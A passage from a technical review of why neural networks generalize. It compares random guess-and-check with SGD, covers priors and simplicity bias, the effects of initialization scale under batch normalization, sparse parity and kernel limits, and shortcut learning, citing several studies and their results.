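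The saving is smaller in deeper networks, because each unit that copies the teacher has to ignore all the spare units in the layer below. With a teacher of width 10 and layers of 1,000 units, this fixes about 10,000 of the million weights between two layers. Giving each unit its own multiplier, as some normalization methods do, reduces the number of fixed values per layer to about 2,100, because a multiplier of zero switches a spare unit off.

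Buzaglo and colleagues also prove that the share of the fitting volume with an error above ε shrinks exponentially as the training set grows beyond the required size. This proves the volume hypothesis for rules with a narrow teacher, but it does not show that random search matches SGD, since both can have a low error while one has a much lower error than the other.

Nobody knows whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated what their bound would require for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would guarantee an error of at most 25% for ResNet50 only if a network with 5% of ResNet50's channels and about 159,000 parameters could label the photographs perfectly. They point out that this is hard to check, because standard training may fail to find such a small network even if one exists.

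With continuous weights, a random network almost never copies a teacher exactly. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang address this for deep ReLU networks by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. They give the spare units negative threshold terms so that these units output zero, which lets most of the other weights attached to them take any value. The resulting set of networks has positive volume and computes nearly the same function as the teacher.

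For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, the error after n examples is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the teacher has width 10 and depth 3 and the large network has 1,000 units per layer, wdWD is about 3% of the number of weights. The bound includes the factor d because small changes to the weights can add up across layers, so a deep teacher may need much smaller intervals. Madhow and Wang improve the bound for certain deep teachers that are less sensitive to these changes.

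### Wrong labels

If some training labels are wrong, a network that fits them all has to disagree with the true rule on those examples, and it may also make more errors on new ones. Researchers call overfitting benign if the error on new examples still approaches the best possible value, catastrophic if the network ends up no better than chance, and tempered if the result is in between.

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for random networks with binary weights that fit a large, noisy training set. The final error depends on the kind of noise. Madhow and Wang obtain a related result for continuous weights, even if an adversary chooses which labels to change. They give the teacher extra units, which produce a narrow spike at each mislabeled example and leave the function unchanged elsewhere.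 This enlarged teacher fits all the labels, so the earlier argument applies to it, but each wrong label makes it larger and so less probable under the prior.

The guarantee is weak when many labels are wrong. For a constant fraction of wrong labels, the upper limit on the test error is roughly that fraction times the network's width, ignoring other factors. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, the limit is already around 100%, which is too high to be informative. A real network's test error may be much lower.

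### A case where random search provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess-and-check can be much worse than gradient descent. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. This is possible if the matrix has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. The learner writes the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. The width is the size of the inner matrices, and the depth is the number of matrices.

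As the width grows, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the measurements. The proof covers networks with no activation and networks whose activation changes sign with its input, such as tanh. Each column of the matrix is a random network's output for a different input, and these inputs are uncorrelated. The networks covered by the proof keep the outputs uncorrelated too, so at very large widths the entries of the matrix become independent Gaussian numbers. The measurements then carry no information about the rest of the matrix. For a product of two matrices without an activation, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix with high probability, under a standard condition on the measurements.

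Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices makes a single direction dominate, so the product gets close to rank one. If the true matrix has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check fails is at most a constant divided by the depth. Here too, the prior helps because it matches the target. The proof doesn't cover targets of higher rank.

Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, including with leaky ReLU, an activation their theorems don't cover. They note that the theorem on width keeps the allowed training error fixed as the width grows, so guess-and-check might still generalize at any given width if it had to fit the measurements more closely. They also note that the theorem on depth uses a different prior, which rescales the weights to keep the size of their product constant.

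The table shows how width and depth affected randomly found networks in the studies above.

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, images | Little change | Worse |
| Zhang, spirals | Worse | Better |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, images | Better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrices | Worse | Better |

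No rule about width or depth holds across all four. The matrix result doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU classifiers, because ReLU layers make the scores of uncorrelated inputs correlated, so the training labels carry information about other inputs however wide the network is.

### Does "more volume" explain anything?

Pakman and colleagues also object to the volume hypothesis as an explanation, even where it is true. Guess-and-check picks networks that fit the training data in proportion to their volume, so saying that good solutions fill most of that volume means the same as saying that guess-and-check usually generalizes. Experiments can test whether this is true, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why.

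They add that how well a network generalizes depends on the rule that labels the images, as well as on the network and the training set. If two rules agree on every training image but disagree on most others, the same weights fit the training set under both rules, but weights that generalize well for one will generalize badly for the other. Any explanation therefore has to account for the rule as well as the volume.

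Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, because the architecture and the random draw determine each function's probability before any data come in. If the true rule is simple and simple functions are highly probable, good solutions occupy a large share of the volume. Berchenko, as well as Buzaglo and colleagues, give redundancy as a reason why simple functions are probable. Starting from simplicity bias removes the circularity, but it still assumes that the true rule is simple, which is as hard to verify for photographs as the existence of a narrow teacher.

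Chiang and colleagues' claim that SGD adds little to generalization is not a tautology, because it leads to a testable prediction that trained networks should generalize no better than random networks that fit the same data. Peleg and Hein's results contradict this prediction for very small training sets, where trained networks scored 96.3% and random ones 82.8%.

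## What does training change that the prior cannot account for?

Changing only the learning rate can move a network's test accuracy by 17 points while its prior stays the same. Finite-width networks can also learn some rules from far fewer examples than their Gaussian processes need, though this may be a failure of the infinite-width approximation rather than of the prior. Trained networks often rely on simple but unreliable cues, but a prior that favours simple functions predicts this.

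### Memory of the starting weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trained network still depends on its starting weights. They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network with residual connections, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in ten classes. They varied the scale of the random starting weights, σ_w, from 0.1 to 2.5 and kept the rest of the training procedure fixed. In the main experiment, they trained ten networks for each combination of 25 values of σ_w, five optimizers and five batch sizes, for a total of 6,250 networks.

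With SGD, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the networks fitted more than 99% of the training images at every scale, but their test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ_w = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ_w = 2.5. The table gives the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, in percentage points, for several training methods.

| Training method | Spread, batch size 16 | Spread, batch size 128 |
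|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 | 21.9 | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Longer training barely helped, but larger steps, a weight penalty or a different optimizer did. Das and colleagues also tried a standard tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a weight penalty, a batch size of 128, and randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. It reached 94.2% at both σ_w = 0.1 and σ_w = 2.5, the only two scales they tested.

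They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from training, not from initialization. That would follow if changing σ_w changed the simplicity bias of the prior, as it does in deep tanh networks, but changing σ_w probably has very little effect on the prior in this network.

### Batch normalization hides the weight scale

ResNet-9 uses batch normalization, which subtracts the average of each unit's values over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. If we double the weights that feed into a unit, its values and their standard deviation both double, and the division cancels the change. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the weights just before batch normalization, as *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) explains.

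The last layer is an exception, because no normalization follows it. Das and colleagues also gave the units random constants whose size did not depend on σ_w. When the last layer's weights are very small, its constants can outweigh the image's effect on the output and put most photographs in the same class. The prior may therefore differ somewhat between the two ends of the sweep, but the earlier layers, which do most of the processing, compute the same thing at every scale.

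The scale has a much larger effect on training. Doubling weights whose scale doesn't affect the loss halves their gradient, because the same movement now changes the weights' direction only half as much. The step is half as long and the weights are twice as large, so each step turns them by a quarter of the original angle. In general, multiplying the starting weights by C has the same effect as dividing their learning rate by C², as *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) points out. Raising σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 therefore divides the effective learning rate by 625.

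If this explains the spread, accuracy should depend mainly on the ratio of the learning rate to σ_w². Das and colleagues' results for plain SGD with a batch size of 128 allow a rough check.

| Learning rate | σ_w | Learning rate / σ_w² | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 82.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.031 | 81.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 72.7% |
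| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.0031 | 67.8% |

Accuracy mostly follows the ratio, although the last two rows differ by five points and some figures come from a single run. The check fails with a batch size of 16. The first two settings gave 88.1% and 81.1%, but at the higher learning rate the networks fitted only about 91% of their training images on average. We shouldn't expect an exact match anyway, because the last layer and the normalization layers have parameters that don't follow the rule.

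Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a smaller gradient doesn't shorten the step. Doubling the weights therefore only halves the relative change per step, which varies by a factor of 25 across the whole sweep instead of 625. This probably explains part of Adam's smaller spread.

The sweep is weak evidence about whether training erases the prior's simplicity bias. If the prior is nearly the same at both scales, we would expect the recipe to reach the same 94.2% from both even if the prior determined the result.

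The same experiments contain better evidence that training matters. At σ_w = 1 and a batch size of 128, plain SGD reached 67.5% test accuracy with a learning rate of 0.001 and 84.8% with a learning rate of 0.1. Adding a small weight penalty at the higher rate raised accuracy to 89.5%. The networks had the same architecture and distribution of starting weights, so they had the same P(f), and nearly all fitted the training data almost perfectly. If training found each function with its posterior probability, the accuracies would have been about equal.

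The sweep also strengthens the earlier concern that larger weights raised test error in the tanh experiments on digits and photographs partly by affecting training. In ResNet-9, larger weights lowered test accuracy by about 26 percentage points, though they probably changed the prior little.

### Why a weight penalty erases the starting scale

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks them a little at every step. In a normalized network, this doesn't change the function directly, but it raises the effective learning rate. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) shows that when a network's function doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, multiplying the starting weights by c and the learning rate by c², while dividing the weight decay by c², leaves the sequence of functions unchanged. If the learning rate and weight decay are instead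 held fixed, large starting weights shrink until the training steps can change their direction substantially, so the starting scale stops mattering.

Das and colleagues calculate how quickly weight decay reduces the effect of the starting weights in a toy model with two weights, a and b, whose output is abx. Without weight decay, gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes a² − b². If training ends at ab = 1, the final value of a² + b² is 2 when a² − b² starts at 0, and about 10.2 when a² − b² starts at 10. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the difference a² − b² by e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

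In the toy model, λt = 0.94 leaves 15% of the difference and λt = 4.7 leaves less than 0.01%. ResNet-9 behaved similarly, with a spread of 17.4 points at λt ≈ 0.94 and 0.9 points at λt ≈ 4.7 when the batch size was 128 and the learning rate was 0.01. The toy model explains how weights can keep a trace of their initial values, but not why this trace should hurt test accuracy, since all its solutions compute the same function.

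### Sparse parity and the limits of a fixed kernel

The Gaussian process, the usual stand-in for the prior, has a fixed kernel, so the data can't change which inputs count as similar. Sparse parity, the parity of a few bits among many, illustrates this limitation. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) used the parity of 4 bits out of 35, which can be chosen in 52,360 ways.

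A kernel method predicts by adding up one fixed function for each training example, and the labels determine only how much of each function to add. Since m functions span at most m dimensions, they can capture on average at most m/52,360 of the variance of each of the 52,360 possible targets. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all inputs alike, so the same limit applies to every target when averaged over random training sets. With 1,000 examples, the Gaussian process can capture at most 1.9% of the variance, and it would need at least 26,180 examples to capture half.

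A trained network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units was not subject to this limit. No unit had learned the target after training on 100 examples, but a few had after training on 1,000. The test error dropped sharply once the training set passed a critical size between these two values, whereas the Gaussian process improved only gradually. In one trained network, 9 of the 512 units correlated strongly with the target, and those units had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31.

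Göring and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. Units that happen to start partly aligned with the target get larger updates, which align them further. As these units reduce the error, the other units receive a weaker signal, and weight decay pulls their weights back towards zero. A simplified theory that treats all units as independent and interchangeable predicted when learning would begin, but greatly underestimated how fast the error would fall. When the researchers let the theory adjust how much weight each input may carry, its predictions closely matched the trained networks.

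Göring and colleagues trained their networks with gradient descent on the full training set, weight decay and added Gaussian noise, rather than with ordinary SGD. Run for long enough with small steps, this method samples from the Bayesian posterior of the finite network, with a Gaussian prior on its weights. If their runs came close to sampling from that posterior, it explains the networks' advantage over the Gaussian process without any special preference of gradient descent.

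The feedback loop disappears at infinite width under the usual scaling, because each unit contributes so little that fitting the data doesn't change the distribution of its weights. So the result is mainly evidence against using the Gaussian process to estimate a finite network's prior and posterior on targets like this one. It doesn't show how ordinary SGD compares with the finite network's posterior.

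### Trained networks and fixed kernels on photographs

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with their neural tangent kernels, fixed kernels that describe training at infinite width. One task was to learn staircase functions, which add up products of more and more inputs, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the kernels'. The kernels did much better on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel performed about equally well up to roughly 10,000 training images.

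The tangent kernel corresponds to a network in which gradient descent trains every layer, as *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) describes. The kernel of the Gaussian process prior corresponds to training only the last layer, yet *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that it usually performs better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, provided that one tunes a regularization term added to the kernel.

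These results suggest that a Gaussian process can come close to a trained network on a few thousand photographs, although the two studies used different architectures. This agrees with the close match between SGD and the posterior on 10,000 handwritten digits. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect feature learning to be an important reason neural networks do better than other methods on larger collections.

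### Changing features without improving them

A network can change its internal representations a lot without generalizing any better. In their study of staircase functions and photographs, Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. They define strength as how far the representations move, and quality as how much lower the network's test error is than its tangent kernel's.

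Researchers trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones, which leave nothing to generalize. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel changed about as much in both cases. On staircase functions, it changed more with correct labels once there were around 3,000 examples, but this difference vanished when the network's output was multiplied by 100, without a corresponding change in test error. Another measure, which tracks how many directions in a layer each feature takes up, also failed to predict generalization in the final layer. With 20,000 examples, the test loss was 6.4 for shuffled labels and 2 × 10^-7 for correct ones, but the pattern people associate with feature learning appeared in the network trained on shuffled labels.

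A change in a network's features is not evidence that the change explains its accuracy. Göring and colleagues don't dispute that good features matter, and they give the gap on staircase functions as an example of features mattering.

The prior may also influence which features a network learns during training. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training with two quantities for each direction in which a function can change. The first, m, is how fast training removes errors in that direction, and the second, b, is how quickly the number of weight settings that produce the function drops as it moves that way. The paper derives that noise in training favours arrangements in which the product of (1/m + b) across directions is small.

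Suppose two directions have speeds of 1 and 4, and the values of b are 1 and 4. Pairing the higher speed with the lower b gives (1/4 + 1)(1 + 4) = 6.25, and the opposite pairing gives (1/4 + 4)(1 + 1) = 8.5. The theory therefore predicts that networks come to learn fastest in the directions that many weight settings can produce. For ReLU networks, under some statistical assumptions, these are the smooth directions. The effect disappears without noise, and the derivation assumes noise that is equally strong in all directions, which random batches don't provide. If the prediction holds for real networks, the volume of weights that produce each function would shape learning even while the kernel changes.

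### Simple cues that fail

A photograph of a water bird usually has water in the background, so a network can often label it correctly from the water alone. A network that does this will fail on a water bird standing on land. Mingard and colleagues cite *The pitfalls of simplicity bias in neural networks* by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) on the danger of a simplicity bias that is too strong. Teney and colleagues' digits with a grey band, described earlier, are a small example of this danger.

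Marty and colleagues calculate when a learner should give up such a shortcut. They assume that it minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and then the training labels given the rule. The shortcut is a shorter rule, but it predicts the labels less well. The learner switches to the reliable rule when the number of examples exceeds

N = (extra bits to describe the reliable rule) / (bits saved per example)

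If the reliable rule takes 1,000 more bits than the shortcut and saves 0.2 bits per label, the switch from the shortcut to the reliable rule happens at 5,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts every training label perfectly, the reliable rule saves nothing, and more data of the same kind will never cause the switch.

A preference for simplicity can also protect a learner from unreliable cues that are complex, such as small background details that reveal where someone took a photograph. A learner with few examples will ignore these cues because they take too many bits to describe, and may start to use them only when it has more data. In that case, a larger training set can make the network less reliable on photographs from new places.

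Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Each digit also had a colour, a simple but unreliable cue, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns, a complex cue. As the training set grew, the networks moved from one cue to another as the theory predicts.

All of this is consistent with the prior. A Bayesian learner makes the same trade-off, with −log₂ P(f) as the description length of a rule f. When a shortcut and a reliable rule both fit every training label, the learner can only use the prior to choose between them, and it usually favors the simpler rule. Shortcuts show that a simplicity bias can suit a task poorly, but they don't show whether the bias came from the prior or from training, because the networks in these experiments were subject to both.

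### Two questions about generalization

The main reply to this evidence is that the prior is meant to explain why large networks generalize at all, not how to improve one that already does. Mingard and colleagues call these the first-order and second-order questions. They accept that SGD can add useful biases of its own, and think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from such biases.

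Gaussian processes and other kernel methods can memorize random labels and still reach low error on real photographs. Their features are fixed, so some high-capacity models can generalize without feature learning.

The reply explains the ResNet experiments well. With plain SGD, a batch size of 128 and the largest starting weights, ResNet-9 still reached 58.6% accuracy on ten classes, where guessing gives 10% and a typical function that fits the training data would do no better. The learning rate made a large difference, but only among networks that already generalized. The reply explains sparse parity less well, because a Gaussian process with 1,000 examples learns almost nothing about the target while a trained network succeeds, so the two differ in whether they generalize at all. Defending the reply requires replacing the Gaussian process with the prior of the finite network.

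One test would compare ordinary SGD with accurate samples from the finite network's posterior, using the same sparse parity and the same training sets. If SGD learned the target from far fewer examples, the prior would not explain why the network generalizes at all there. A similar gap has already been found outside classification, on very wide matrix products, where gradient descent recovers the right answer and guess-and-check fails. The gaps between random search and SGD on small sets of digits are weaker evidence, because both methods did much better than chance.

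Another test would be to train networks whose prior has only a weak simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues report that SGD could not overcome this weak bias in their tanh networks with σ_w = 8, which generalized poorly even on simple Boolean targets. But they usually stopped training at the first perfect fit, and they didn't set out to improve these networks with the methods that worked for ResNet-9. If a higher learning rate or noisier batches made the same networks generalize well on simple targets, a simplicity-biased prior would not be necessary for generalization.

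Success with weight decay would be harder to interpret, because weight decay also changes the prior. In the noisy gradient descent that Göring and colleagues used for sparse parity, each weight's prior variance equals the noise strength divided by the weight decay strength. Stronger weight decay therefore means sampling from the posterior of a prior with smaller weights, and in tanh networks smaller weights restore the simplicity bias. One could then argue that training succeeded only because it used a prior more biased toward simple functions.
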